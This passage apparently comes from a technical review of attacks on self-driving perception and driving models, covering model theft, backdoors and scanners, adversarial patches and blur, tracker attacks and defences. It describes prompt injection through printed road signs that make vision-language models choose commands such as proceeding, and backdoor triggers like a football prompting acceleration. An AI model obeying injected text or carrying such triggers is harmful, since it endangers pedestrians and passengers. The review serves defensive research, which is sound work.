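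The other way to copy a model is to take it from the vehicle's hardware. The parameters have to be stored in the car, and anyone who buys the car can examine its computer for as long as they like. Encryption protects the stored file, but the computer has to decrypt the parameters to use them, so an attacker who has broken into the system may be able to read them from memory. A side-channel attack can also reveal something about a model through physical traces such as power consumption. Gupta and Passerone list side channels, insiders, malware and compromised storage among the ways to steal data from connected vehicles, and that data can include model files. Tencent's researchers showed that outsiders can break into the driving computer of a production car when they did so in a Tesla and read its network's scores.

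With an exact copy, the attacker has white-box access and can refine an evasion attack offline. Sato's road patches worked far less often on other versions of openpilot than on the one they were made for, which suggests how much an exact copy helps. Attacks developed on a rough copy made from queries would probably have a success rate between those two, and a software update could make any copy less useful. Attackers can also work without a copy. Parsons and Li designed their trigger on a different detector, although they trained that detector partly on the same public recordings as the target.

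### Searching for backdoors

A developer who controls the training data can search it for triggers. Liao and colleagues gave 100 of their poisoned pictures to a vision-language model and asked it to find anything unusual. It flagged only 6 per cent of the pictures with cones and 3 per cent of those with mud, probably because both are common on roads.

A buyer often has only the finished model. Reese and colleagues describe two main ways to examine it, one of which is weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar models for reference, but in large networks the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect.

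Trigger inversion, which they call arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, works backwards from the output. Neural Cleanse, as summarised in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), searches for small changes that push pictures into a given class. If turning arbitrary signs into warning signs requires changing a third of the picture, but a patch the size of a sticky note turns them into speed limit signs, the tester has reason to suspect a backdoor. The search takes a lot of computing power. Han and colleagues also point out that Neural Cleanse cannot be applied to their lane detectors, which have no classes to test. The same objection applies to STRIP, which checks inputs during operation by overlaying other pictures on the camera image and flags the image if the predicted class hardly changes.

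A backdoor in an object detector can let one trigger affect every object in the scene. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* that existing methods do not reliably detect such backdoors. Their method examines the detector's candidate boxes before non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. In a poisoned model, the mix of classes among these boxes differs from the mix in the training data, even in pictures without the trigger. The method's average accuracy was 27 percentage points higher than the best existing method's. Wang and colleagues tested it on two general photo collections rather than driving data. To use it, a buyer would need to know how often each class occurred in the training set.

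Scanners for poisoned models also raise false alarms. Reese and colleagues found that honestly trained models often develop "natural" Trojans, shortcuts that react to a pattern much as a planted backdoor would. Suppose a scanner catches 90 per cent of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. If one model in 1,000 is poisoned, about 50 of every 51 models the scanner flags will be clean. Alarms caused by natural shortcuts don't prove sabotage, but they may still be worth investigating because an attacker can exploit those shortcuts too.

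Finding a backdoor is easier than removing it. Liao and colleagues retrained a poisoned lane detector on clean data for 50 passes, and the attack's success rate fell only from 74 to 64 per cent. They also tried pruning, which deletes neurons to try to remove those that respond to the trigger. Deleting 400 of the 512 neurons in one layer cut the success rate to 16 per cent, but accuracy on clean pictures fell from 74 to 21 per cent. Reese and colleagues call complete removal unsolved. A carmaker with trustworthy data is therefore safer training a new model than repairing the old one, but one that bought the finished model may not have that data.

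## Attacks on end-to-end and language-based driving models

Most attacks described so far target one part of a modular system, such as the object or lane detector. End-to-end models replace several of these parts with one trained network. Some newer ones also process language, so an attacker can try written words instead of optimised patterns.

### From modules to models that write explanations

Transfuser and Interfuser are end-to-end research models, usually called driving agents, that combine camera images with LiDAR data. Transfuser compresses both into 512 numbers, from which another network predicts waypoints, the positions the car should reach next. A conventional controller converts the waypoints into steering, throttle and brake commands. Interfuser also outputs a map of nearby objects and information about traffic rules, which a hand-written safety controller uses to restrict the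 car's actions.

A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text. DriveLM, a research system, gives such a model six photos from around the car and a series of questions, such as which objects matter and which actions could cause a collision. The model then chooses an action, for example "brake".

NVIDIA's Alpamayo also plans the car's path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how it works. The language part receives camera images, the car's recent motion and a text prompt, and writes a short explanation that links a driving decision to its causes. A second network refines random noise in several steps into the acceleration and curvature values that define the path. This network can access the language part's internal data on the images and the prompt as well as the explanation, so the path doesn't have to follow from the explanation.

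The attack studies in this section used research set-ups, and none tested a production car on a public road. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three driving agents in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* and knew of no deployed vehicle that used any of them. In early 2026, Ling, Hu and colleagues wrote in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* that the need to react in real time limited the use of vision-language models in safety-critical control. In cars, such models mainly described scenes and answered questions.

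### Blur, interference and ghost objects

In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) had Transfuser and Interfuser drive a 1,130-metre route with dense traffic in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They altered the camera images in three ways: blur of the kind that sound can cause, coloured stripes of the kind that electromagnetic interference could cause in the camera's circuits, and faint ghost objects added digitally within a small L∞ budget.

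They measured the result with CARLA's driving score,

DS = R × P,

where R is the percentage of the route completed. P starts at 1 and shrinks with every offence. The simulator multiplies it by 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle therefore scores 60, and one that hits five scores about 8.

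| Change to the camera images | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur in every image | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur in every 4th image | 18 | 26.1 |
| Blur in every 11th image | 36 | 70 |
| Ghost objects in every image, smaller budget | 23.4 | 70 |
| Ghost objects in every image, larger budget | 5.4 | 50 |
| Strong interference in every image | 0.3 | 60 |
| Strong interference in every 4th image | 100 | 12.6 |
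| Strong interference in every 11th image | 21.6 | 100 |

The abstract's figure of "up to 99%" refers to the worst of these falls. With blur in every image, Transfuser completed 65 per cent of the route, hit something 11 times and ran three red lights. Its other near-zero score came under constant strong interference, because the car got stuck after about 3 metres, though it committed no offences.

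Sahu and colleagues assumed an attacker who only wants to disrupt the driving and cannot query the agent or see its parameters. This attacker knows little but had a lot of control in the experiment, because the researchers changed the images in software, in all the cameras and in exactly the frames they chose. They didn't use real sound or interference, and a real attacker would need access to the car's image data to insert the ghost objects. The LiDAR data stayed correct throughout, but combining it with the camera images did not protect either agent from constant blur.

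Some results in the table are hard to explain as effects of an attack. Interfuser scored 100 in three of its nine runs with interference. Without an attack it scored 74.2, driving so cautiously that it ran out of time. The researchers note that simulation runs vary by chance and that the effect depends on which part of the scene a stripe covers. With one route and one reported run per setting, the smaller differences mean little. The collapse under constant blur is probably real, since it affected both agents and worsened steadily as more images were blurred.

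The detector named in the paper's title looks for inconsistencies between the three cameras and between successive images. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, but it had been trained on the same three attacks in the same simulator. The researchers did not test it against an attacker who knows about the detector.

### When ordinary code overrules the model

Wong and colleagues placed adversarial patches on roads in CARLA and attacked three agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails. They assumed the attacker knows the parameters of the neural network that processes the camera images, but not the rest of the agent. They designed some patches to stop the car and others to steer it off course.

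The stopping patches worked on all three agents. On TCP, three repetitions gave the same result, while a patch of random noise had no effect. The researchers had to correct the patch's colours for the simulator's lighting. They also switched off lighting effects on the patch, which made the attack easier than on a real road.

The steering patches changed the networks' predictions, but the cars stayed in their lanes. TCP and NEAT compare the direction of the predicted waypoints with the direction of the next GPS target on the route, and if the two differ too much, a rule steers towards the target instead. Even when the researchers replaced the predicted direction with a constant left turn, the car stayed in its lane. When they disabled the GPS rule in TCP, the patch pushed the car out of its lane. With its rule disabled, NEAT still followed the bend, probably because its controller smoothed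 out the false prediction.

Wong and colleagues calculate that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30 per cent of locations in the simulated town. The rule doesn't help against a false stop, because a stationary car is not heading in the wrong direction. It also relies on correct GPS data, which the attacker in this study could not change.

### Signs that act as commands

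*QuISE* (2026) distinguishes two ways a vision-language model can misuse text in a picture. The model can treat the text as evidence about what the picture shows, or as an instruction. The first problem is widespread. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites the SCAM benchmark, in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 models by 26 per cent on average.

The second attack is a form of prompt injection, which slips instructions into a language model's input. The model converts the operator's prompt and the camera image into the same kind of internal representation and processes them together. Ling and colleagues point out that it may then follow words on a poster without verifying their source.

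Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, searched for signs that make a model give a chosen command. Signs that simply stated the command often failed. At a crossing with pedestrians, DriveLM running on OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly braked despite a sign that said "Proceed", but it chose to go ahead when the researchers changed the sign's colours. Their method therefore optimises both the wording and the appearance of the sign over several pictures of a scene. The attacker can query the model and knows its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) but not its parameters.

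The researchers tested GPT-4o and InternVL, a smaller model with public weights. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's chosen answer without and with the sign. The driving and drone tests used pictures that the researchers had not used to design the signs.

| Task | Type of test | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a driving action (DriveLM) | Sign added digitally to real street photos | 2.1% → 81.9% | 33.1% → 51.3% |
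| Identify a police car from a drone | Simulated images | 0% → 91.0% | 15.0% → 66.5% |
| Choose a roof for an emergency landing | Simulated images | 0% → 71.4% | 21.9% → 52.2% |
| Stop for an obstacle, sign on the obstacle | Printed sign, small robot car | 4.3% → 87.8% | 17.4% → 54.3% |
| Stop for an obstacle, sign beside the route | Printed sign, small robot car | 4.3% → 92.5% | 17.4% → 42.1% |

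The effect on GPT-4o is large in every row. For InternVL in the driving task, each of the two rates has an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points, so the sign may have made little difference. InternVL also performed poorly without a sign, directing the robot car towards an obstacle 17 per cent of the time.

Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was easier to attack because it reads text better. They also found that signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English could work, which would make an attack less obvious to some passers-by. In one example, the model followed the attacker's sign instead of a real stop sign.

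The robot tests show that a printed sign can still work as an attack when the lighting and viewing angle change. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), the tests took place in the corridors of a university building, which are much simpler than a road. The success rates are based on the model's commands for individual pictures, so they don't measure how often a moving car would crash. A car that queries the model several times a second might brake again after one wrong answer, or might get the same wrong answer each time. Neither model was trained specifically for driving.

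Ling and colleagues removed the assumption that the attacker knows what the operator has asked. If x is the scene, t the text on the sign and p the operator's question, they look for the text that achieves

max E[S(f(x ⊕ t, p), y*)], averaged over possible questions p.

Here f is the model, ⊕ means placing the text in the scene, and S measures how closely the answer matches the attacker's goal y*. This resembles expectation over transformation, but it averages over different questions instead of viewing angles. Models were also more likely to follow a sign that addressed them by the name in their prompt.

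One attack, tested on ten models doing question answering, planning and navigation, succeeded 70 to 98 per cent of the time in simulation and more than 80 per cent of the time with printed text and a camera on an unmanned ground vehicle. These rates are high for an attacker who cannot query the target system. But the main example is an assistant that gives directions in a shopping centre, so the results are stronger evidence about reading scenes than about controlling a car.

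### Spelling mistakes and written reasoning

In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) attacked two versions of Alpamayo through its text prompt and left the camera images unchanged. They changed capitalization, scrambled words or added wrong characters, as a faulty speech recognition system might.

In one test, researchers tried several corrupted prompts on each of 195 recorded scenes and counted a success if any of them worked. The prompts changed the meaning of the first version's explanations in 76 to 89 per cent of scenes, depending on which part of the explanation they targeted. Repeated attempts raise such figures. If a single attempt worked 20 per cent of the time, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success in 89 per cent of scenes.

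The other test is more informative because the model drove a simulated car and got only one randomly corrupted prompt at each step. Across 50 scenes, the attacks changed the car's path in up to 72 per cent of runs and the model's explanation in up to 62 per cent. A path counted as changed if, for several consecutive steps, the car deviated from the recorded route by more than it did with a clean prompt. This did not necessarily mean an accident, but collisions and driving in the wrong lane became more common.

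*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes Alpamayo 1's path as correctly reflecting its written reasoning. Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that the two were only weakly linked under attack. Sometimes the explanation changed but the path did not, and sometimes the car went badly off course while the explanation barely changed. A monitor that checks only the explanation could therefore miss a dangerous path. Simple rules that filter the prompt prevented much of the damage. This is plausible for misspelled words, but such rules would not stop an attack that uses a correctly spelled sign in the camera image.

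Some corrupted prompts made the explanation much longer or stopped the model from producing one. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies how text in a robot's surroundings can cause a similar delay.

### A football in the street

Attackers can also plant backdoors in language-based driving models, either through the training data or by supplying the model themselves. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a supplier who trains a model to recommend acceleration whenever a football appears in the street. This trigger is dangerous because children may be running after the ball.

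*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* describes an attack that combines graffiti as a visual trigger with a trigger in the language of the text input. With 2.5 per cent of the training data poisoned, the attack on the DriveVLM-Large model succeeded 90 per cent of the time on average, with a false positive rate of 0 per cent. If an attacker needs both triggers, the attack is harder to carry out than one using graffiti alone, because the attacker must also influence the text input.

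### Whether context makes a model harder to fool

Developers hope that vision-language models will handle unusual situations better because they can use context. A model that recognises a pedestrian crossing could still brake even if it misreads a sign. Using context might also help these models resist attacks, and Burbano and colleagues have some evidence for this. They tested conventional adversarial patches on LLaVA, another vision-language model, in the drone landing task. A patch covering 5.5 per cent of the image succeeded 10 per cent of the time, and one covering 64 per cent succeeded 40 per cent of the time.

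The researchers think step-by-step reasoning made the model more resistant because their patch targeted only the final answer. But they also suggest that the smaller patch may have been too small. They tested only one patch method on one model. A fairer test would attack the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning, and use patches designed to disrupt the reasoning as well as the answer.

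Their sign experiments suggest the opposite. In the robot test, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but the model still gave the wrong command, citing the sign as a reason to move forward. Reasoning may therefore help against meaningless patterns while making a car more vulnerable to meaningful text, which is also easier for an attacker to produce.

Ignoring all text would block these signs, but a car also has to obey temporary signs and road workers holding written instructions. Burbano and colleagues argue that a model must judge whether an instruction is appropriate in its current situation. Wong's results suggest it would also help to have separate code check the resulting action. A rule that forbids driving into an obstacle detected by LiDAR would work regardless of a sign's text, provided the attacker hasn't also deceived the LiDAR.

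## Whether a perception error changes how the vehicle drives

A neural network's error does not necessarily change how the car drives, because the tracker, the planner or another sensor may compensate for it. Researchers measure an attack's success at three points between the detector and the brakes, and the same attack can score very differently at each.

The most common measure is the error per image, which does not by itself show whether a car would hit anything. Chen and colleagues used it to compare openpilot's distance estimates with and without an attack, frame by frame. Liao, Yan and colleagues used it in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* to measure the effects of simulated electromagnetic interference with cameras. Under the strongest interference, the YOLOP model's average precision for objects in clear weather fell from 0.76 to 0.26, while its score for outlining the drivable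 road fell only from 0.91 to 0.81.

The next measure is whether an error lasts long enough during an approach for the system to act on it. This matters even without an attacker, as when an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in 2018. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the car detected the pedestrian about six seconds before the collision but kept changing her classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown". The planning software therefore never produced a reasonable way to avoid her.

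The last measure is whether the vehicle makes a wrong manoeuvre. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) records how much of its route a simulated car completes, and how often it crashes, leaves the road, strays from the route or gets stuck. This distinguishes a car that stops from one that an attacker steers off the road. The results also depend on the thresholds used. In the simulator tests by Sahu and colleagues, a car counted as blocked only after 180 seconds, so one that stood in traffic for two minutes would not have been counted.

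### Three frames out of five

Suppose the software accepts a sign once the detector finds it in at least three of five successive frames, and an attack hides the sign in 80 per cent of frames. If the frames are independent, the chance of at least three detections in five is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058,

or about 6 per cent. But the car gets more than one chance. At 20 frames per second, a five-second approach produces 100 frames, or 20 separate windows of five. The chance that at least one window contains enough detections is

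1 − (1 − 0.058)²⁰ ≈ 0.70.

An attack that hides the sign in four frames out of five would therefore fail on about 70 per cent of approaches. It would fail more often if the software checked the latest five frames after each new frame.

Successive real frames are correlated because they show almost the same scene from almost the same position. Detections and misses therefore come in runs, and the result depends on how long the runs last. If each run lasts exactly one window, the detector finds the sign in all five frames or in none. Each window then has a 20 per cent chance of success, and the chance that at least one of 20 windows succeeds is 99 per cent. If a run lasts for the whole approach, the detector finds the sign in every frame or in none, and the chance of success is only 20 per cent.

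The average also leaves out when the detections happen. If they all come in the last few metres, the software accepts the sign too late for the car to stop.

### A simulated car and a printed stop sign

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Ningfei Wang and colleagues printed full-size stop signs carrying three published attacks: RP2, from Eykholt and colleagues, and the later SIB and FTE. They filmed the signs from the road, from 45 metres away down to 4 metres, and calculated how often four detectors found them in each distance range. They then simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 40 to 56 km/h and deleted detections at the measured rates. The simulated car used a standard tracker, Apollo's planner and the kind of speed controller that openpilot uses.

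The attacks hid the sign in up to 71 per cent of frames, but the car never crossed the stop line. They worked best far from the sign and often failed closer to it. At 48 km/h, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, the YOLOv3 detector still found it in 90 per cent of frames under the SIB attack, so the tracker was already tracking the sign while the car still had room to stop.

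The 71 per cent figure also overstates the attack's effect. It is the average share of frames in which YOLOv2 missed the stop sign over the whole approach, but YOLOv2 found no stop signs beyond 20 metres even without an attack. The same calculation gives about 66 per cent for an unaltered sign.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the car. Earlier attackers had optimised their patterns for all apparent sizes of the sign equally, but a camera doesn't record all sizes equally often. A sign of width L at distance D appears in the image with size s = fL/D, where f is the focal length. If the car drives at constant speed v and the camera takes η frames per second, the number of frames per unit of apparent size is

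ηLf / (v s²).

The camera therefore records a sign about 50 pixels wide four times as often as one about 100 pixels wide. The redesigned attacks followed this distribution and concentrated on the distances that decide the outcome, from the farthest distance at which the detector finds the sign down to the shortest braking distance.

| Attack and detector | Frames missed at the decisive distances, before and after | Stop line crossed after redesign, 40 km/h | 48 km/h | 56 km/h |
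|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 33% → 85% | 100% | – | – |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 34% → 66% | 40% | 100% | – |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 27% → 57% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

Before the redesign, every stop-line crossing rate in this table was zero. The 10 per cent result needed a further adjustment to the pattern.

The finding that the original attacks had no effect on driving depends on how hard the car brakes. The braking distance is v²/(2a), where v is the initial speed and a is the deceleration. From 56 km/h, a car needs about 20 metres at 6 m/s², which the researchers treat as maximum braking, but 36 metres at 3.4 m/s². At the lower deceleration, the original FTE attack made the car cross the line in 20 per cent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50 per cent with Autoware's.

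The finding also doesn't extend to pedestrians. When the team simulated an existing attack that uses a patterned T-shirt, the car hit the pedestrian in 47 per cent of runs on average, rising to 82 per cent after the redesign. The researchers give no collision rate for a plain T-shirt, so the pattern may not have caused all of those collisions.

Apollo's tracker drops an object after six misses in a row. The simulation deleted detections at random within each stretch, as if the frames were independent. On that assumption, a detector that finds the sign in 90 per cent of frames has about a one-in-a-million chance of missing it in any given six consecutive frames. Real misses come in runs, so the original attacks may be somewhat more dangerous than the simulation suggests. However, the attackers knew each detector's internals, and the study used no real car.

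### Thirty combinations and two successes

The same group then tested printed signs on commercial cars. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four of these five models, from 2023 and 2024: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. The researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which car was which and called them C1 to C4. C1 recognised only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limit signs, and C2 both.

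The team used RP2, SIB and FTE again, this time without knowledge of the cars' software. They optimised each attack on two research detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They then attached the patterns to stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a car park. Each car drove past each sign three times at about 8 km/h in bright daylight. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

| Car and sign | Attacks that worked | Remembers a sign |
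|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2, stop sign | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2, speed limit sign | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3, speed limit sign | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4, speed limit sign | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The two successful attacks, RP2 optimised on Faster R-CNN and SIB optimised on YOLOv5, hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. The other 28 combinations failed in every run. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, whereas the attacks' developers had reported an average of 52 per cent for transfer to other models. FTE failed on all four cars, although its developers had reported a success against an unnamed commercial vehicle.

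Three runs per combination are enough to show that C2 has a serious weakness, but they cannot rule out moderate success elsewhere. An attack that works half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight. The low speed probably also made the attacks harder. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 8 km/h but less than 4 seconds at 50 km/h, so the cameras had far more chances to detect the sign than they would in traffic.

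Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate is generous, because they counted all sales of five brands after testing one model from each of four.

An attack counted as successful if the sign was missing from the car's display when the driver needed it. Many sign-recognition systems only inform the driver, who can still see the real sign and stop. Wang and colleagues give Tesla as an example of a company whose cars react automatically to recognised signs, but they did not test any car's driving response. Their result for C2 therefore shows that a perception error lasted for a whole approach, but not whether it would change how a car drives.

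### Signs the car remembers

While investigating why so many attacks failed, the team found that most of the cars keep a sign in memory after it is out of view. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it, waited 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory in every run and dropped it only after passing its position, but C1 never kept it. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a lost object for no more than three seconds.

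An attacker who wants to hide a sign from a car with this kind of memory has to succeed at every moment when the car could store the sign. An attacker who wants to create a false sign has to succeed only once. If an approach contains m such moments and the attack works with probability x at each, the chances are

- xᵐ for hiding a real sign, and
- 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ for creating a false one.

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the attacker hides a real sign 3 per cent of the time and creates a false one 97 per cent of the time. Hiding is never easier than creating at the same x, because xᵐ is at most x and 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ is at least x.

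Wang and colleagues extended these formulas to let x vary with distance, then applied them to outdoor measurements made by running research detectors on printed stop signs.

| Attack | Attacker's knowledge | Average success per frame | Estimated success against a car that remembers signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding with RP2 | White-box | 57% | 7% |
| Hiding with SIB | White-box | 87% | 45% |
| Hiding with FTE | White-box | 48% | 5% |
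| Hiding, average of the three | Black-box | 39% | 13% |

The estimates for false signs made with SIB are much higher, at 88 per cent with white-box knowledge and 64 per cent without it. Nassi and colleagues briefly showed phantom signs to cars. Memory could also make these signs more effective, because the car might keep reacting after the image has gone, but nobody has tested whether this happened in their experiments.

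Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major factor in the attacks' failure on commercial cars. It cannot be the whole explanation, because C1 had no memory and still resisted all six attacks, while the only car that any attack fooled had memory. The formulas also multiply the probabilities, which assumes that success at one distance is independent of success at the next. If a pattern that works at 20 metres tends to work at 15 as well, hiding a sign is easier than the estimates suggest.

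For attacks that change a sign's label, the researchers leave open whether the car keeps its first reading of the sign or replaces it with a later one. If it keeps the first, the attacker has to fool it from far away. If a later reading replaces the first, the displayed limit depends on what the car reads in the last few metres before a speed limit sign.

### Attacks on the tracker

Remembering a position works for signs because they stay in place. For cars and pedestrians, the system relies on its tracker, which adds an object after several detections and drops it after several misses. In the 2023 simulations, Apollo's tracker was set to four detections and six misses, Autoware's to three and five, and a research tracker's settings allowed 40 misses. At 20 frames per second, an attacker has to hide an object for 0.3 seconds to erase it from Apollo's tracker, or for 2 seconds with the research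 settings.

An attacker can also leave the object visible and move its bounding box. A tracker predicts where each box should appear next and looks for a detection nearby. If an attack shifts a pedestrian's box half a metre sideways between two frames, the pedestrian seems to move at 10 metres per second. The tracker smooths out such jumps, but it may still predict that the pedestrian is leaving the lane. When the attack stops, the correct box no longer matches the prediction. The old track then continues in the wrong direction, and the tracker needs several new detections before it starts a new track for the pedestrian.

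An attack on a few frames can therefore cause an error that lasts longer than the attack. With Apollo's settings, the pedestrian would be without a correct track for about 0.2 seconds after the attack, and the false track would last for about 0.3 seconds. With the research settings, the false track could last for 2 seconds. Allowing more missed detections before deleting a track makes real objects harder to erase, but it also makes false tracks last longer.

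*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) presented the first attack on software that tracks several objects at once. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) extended the idea to pedestrian trackers and reports better results on standard benchmarks than existing attacks on detection. These benchmarks use recorded video, so they can show that a tracker confuses pedestrians with one another, but not whether that error would make a car brake too late.

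SlowTrack, an attack by Ma and colleagues, adds so many false bounding boxes that detection and tracking take too long. When they tested its effect on driving, it caused a crash in 95 per cent of cases. However, the attacker must first break into the car's computer to change the images inside it.

### From altered input to accident

SlowTrack is one of 21 studies in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, whose final version Tehrani, Kim and colleagues published in June 2026. They started from 9,748 search results and kept only studies in which an attack on a neural network led to a failure of the whole vehicle. They then sorted the studies by 12 features, including the attacker's abilities, the model's error and the vehicle's reaction. Four of the studies show how differently an error can travel:

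| What the attacker changes | What the system gets wrong | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|---|
| A patch on the back of a lorry, disguised as an advertisement | Misses the lorry or places it too far away | May run into the lorry |
| A pattern on a roadside billboard | Predicts the wrong steering angle | Leaves the road or hits something |
| A small 3D-printed object on the road | Reports another car | Changes lane or stops |
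| Object data inside the car, altered by malware | Reports that a car is moving into its lane | Brakes hard |

Tehrani and colleagues describe two ways an attacker can use an altered input to cause a driving failure. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the model error that should produce a particular manoeuvre, such as reversing the predicted steering angle in a bend so that the car leaves its lane. In an untargeted attack, the attacker causes any error and waits to see what the car does. Targeting works better but requires more knowledge of the vehicle. The redesigned stop-sign attacks are an example of targeting, because the team chose the distances at which a missed sign would prevent the car from stopping.

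The 21 studies show that perception errors can change how a vehicle drives, but not how often, because Tehrani and colleagues excluded studies that reported no vehicle failure. Most of the 21 used simulators, and only one reported a collision with a pedestrian. Tehrani and colleagues also found little research on why some model errors never affect the vehicle. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* describes a similar gap for real hardware. It reports how attacks on physical platforms changed control, computing load and response time.

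### How much this matters on real roads

Sceptics can cite the 28 failures in 30 combinations as evidence that attacks are fragile. Somebody who wants cars to miss a stop sign can more simply cover it or take it down, which requires no knowledge of neural networks and also affects human drivers. An EU risk assessment, covered in a later section, found no recorded adversarial attack on vehicle perception in the field.

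The attacks on C2 are the best evidence against the claim of fragility. They worked every time on a recent car from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States, and the researchers designed them using only publicly available detectors. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already claimed consistent success against a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving, also without access to its internals. These results show that some cars are vulnerable, but they don't support the common assumption that the same stickers would fool most cars.

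The objection that an attacker could use simple sabotage instead is stronger when the attacker wants to cause one accident at one junction. But a missing stop sign endangers everyone and passers-by may soon report it, while a stickered sign can stay in place longer because people can still read it. If many cars run the same recognition software, one successful pattern could work on all of them, and the attacker could put it up in many places. The manufacturer could also fix the weakness in all those cars with one software update if it learned of it. Wang and colleagues told C2's manufacturer about their results.

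The lack of recorded attacks is harder to interpret because an attack may be mistaken for an accident. If a driver assistance system misses a stop sign altered with stickers and the driver isn't paying attention, the crash may look like the result of an ordinary software error and a careless driver. To identify the attack, investigators would have to examine the sign and suspect the stickers. After the Uber crash, however, investigators reconstructed how the software had classified the pedestrian in the final seconds. A series of fatal attacks would probably have attracted similar scrutiny, so the absence of records is better evidence against frequent serious attacks than against occasional minor ones.

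## Defences and how their strength is measured

A manufacturer that learns of a successful attack, as C2's manufacturer did from Wang and colleagues, can add similar altered images with the correct labels to the network's training data. This is called adversarial training. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) rated it the most successful defence among those without a mathematical guarantee.

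### Training on altered images

Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Adversarial training first lets a simulated attacker do the most harm that the perturbation budget allows:

min E[max L(f(x + δ), y)].

The inner maximum is taken over every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and the outer minimum over the network's parameters. In each round, software attacks the current network, for example with PGD, and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images. It repeats the attack each round because the network has changed. With ten PGD steps per image, training takes roughly eleven times as long as ordinary training, but the finished network runs just as fast. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* treats the one-step attack as a simple approximation of the inner maximum and a combination of several attacks as a better one.

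The network learns to resist only the changes that the simulated attacker is allowed to make. A sticker far exceeds a budget of 8/255, so a developer worried about stickers has to train with them. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, retrained a small YOLO detector on stop signs with adversarial patches. After retraining, the success rates of three stop-sign attacks fell from 70 to 85 per cent of images to 15 to 19 per cent.

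The adversarial training did not protect pedestrian detection. A square patch on a person succeeded in 59 per cent of images before the training and 65 per cent after it. The detector's average precision on ordinary photos also fell, from 56.2 to 53.9 per cent. Wu and colleagues had an interest in showing the weaknesses of adversarial training because they were comparing it with their own defence, but the result fits the formula.

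### Cleaning the image first

A filter changes the image before it reaches the network, to try to destroy the attacker's pattern. Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. Bit-depth reduction rounds the colour values. Randomisation resizes the image, pads it or adds noise at random, so the attacker cannot predict the exact pixels.

Diffusion models, which are trained to turn noise into realistic images, can go further by redrawing an attacked image as a plausible clean one. Chen and colleagues tested DiffPIR, a diffusion method that alternates between removing noise and adjusting the result to stay close to the camera image.

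Chen and colleagues compared these filters with adversarial training on openpilot's distance estimates and YOLOv8's stop-sign detection. Their adversarial training used a mixture of four kinds of altered image. The distance columns show the average error under the self-tuning PGD, which is positive when openpilot overestimates the distance to the car ahead and negative when it underestimates it. The other columns show the share of stop signs detected under the one-step attack and RP2, the sticker method from Eykholt and colleagues.

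| Defence | Error at 0–20 m | Error at 60–80 m | Signs found, one-step attack | Signs found, RP2 | Extra time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 m | 8.5 m | 61% | 84% | – |
| Median blurring | 25.6 m | 2.2 m | 75% | 84% | About 20 ms |
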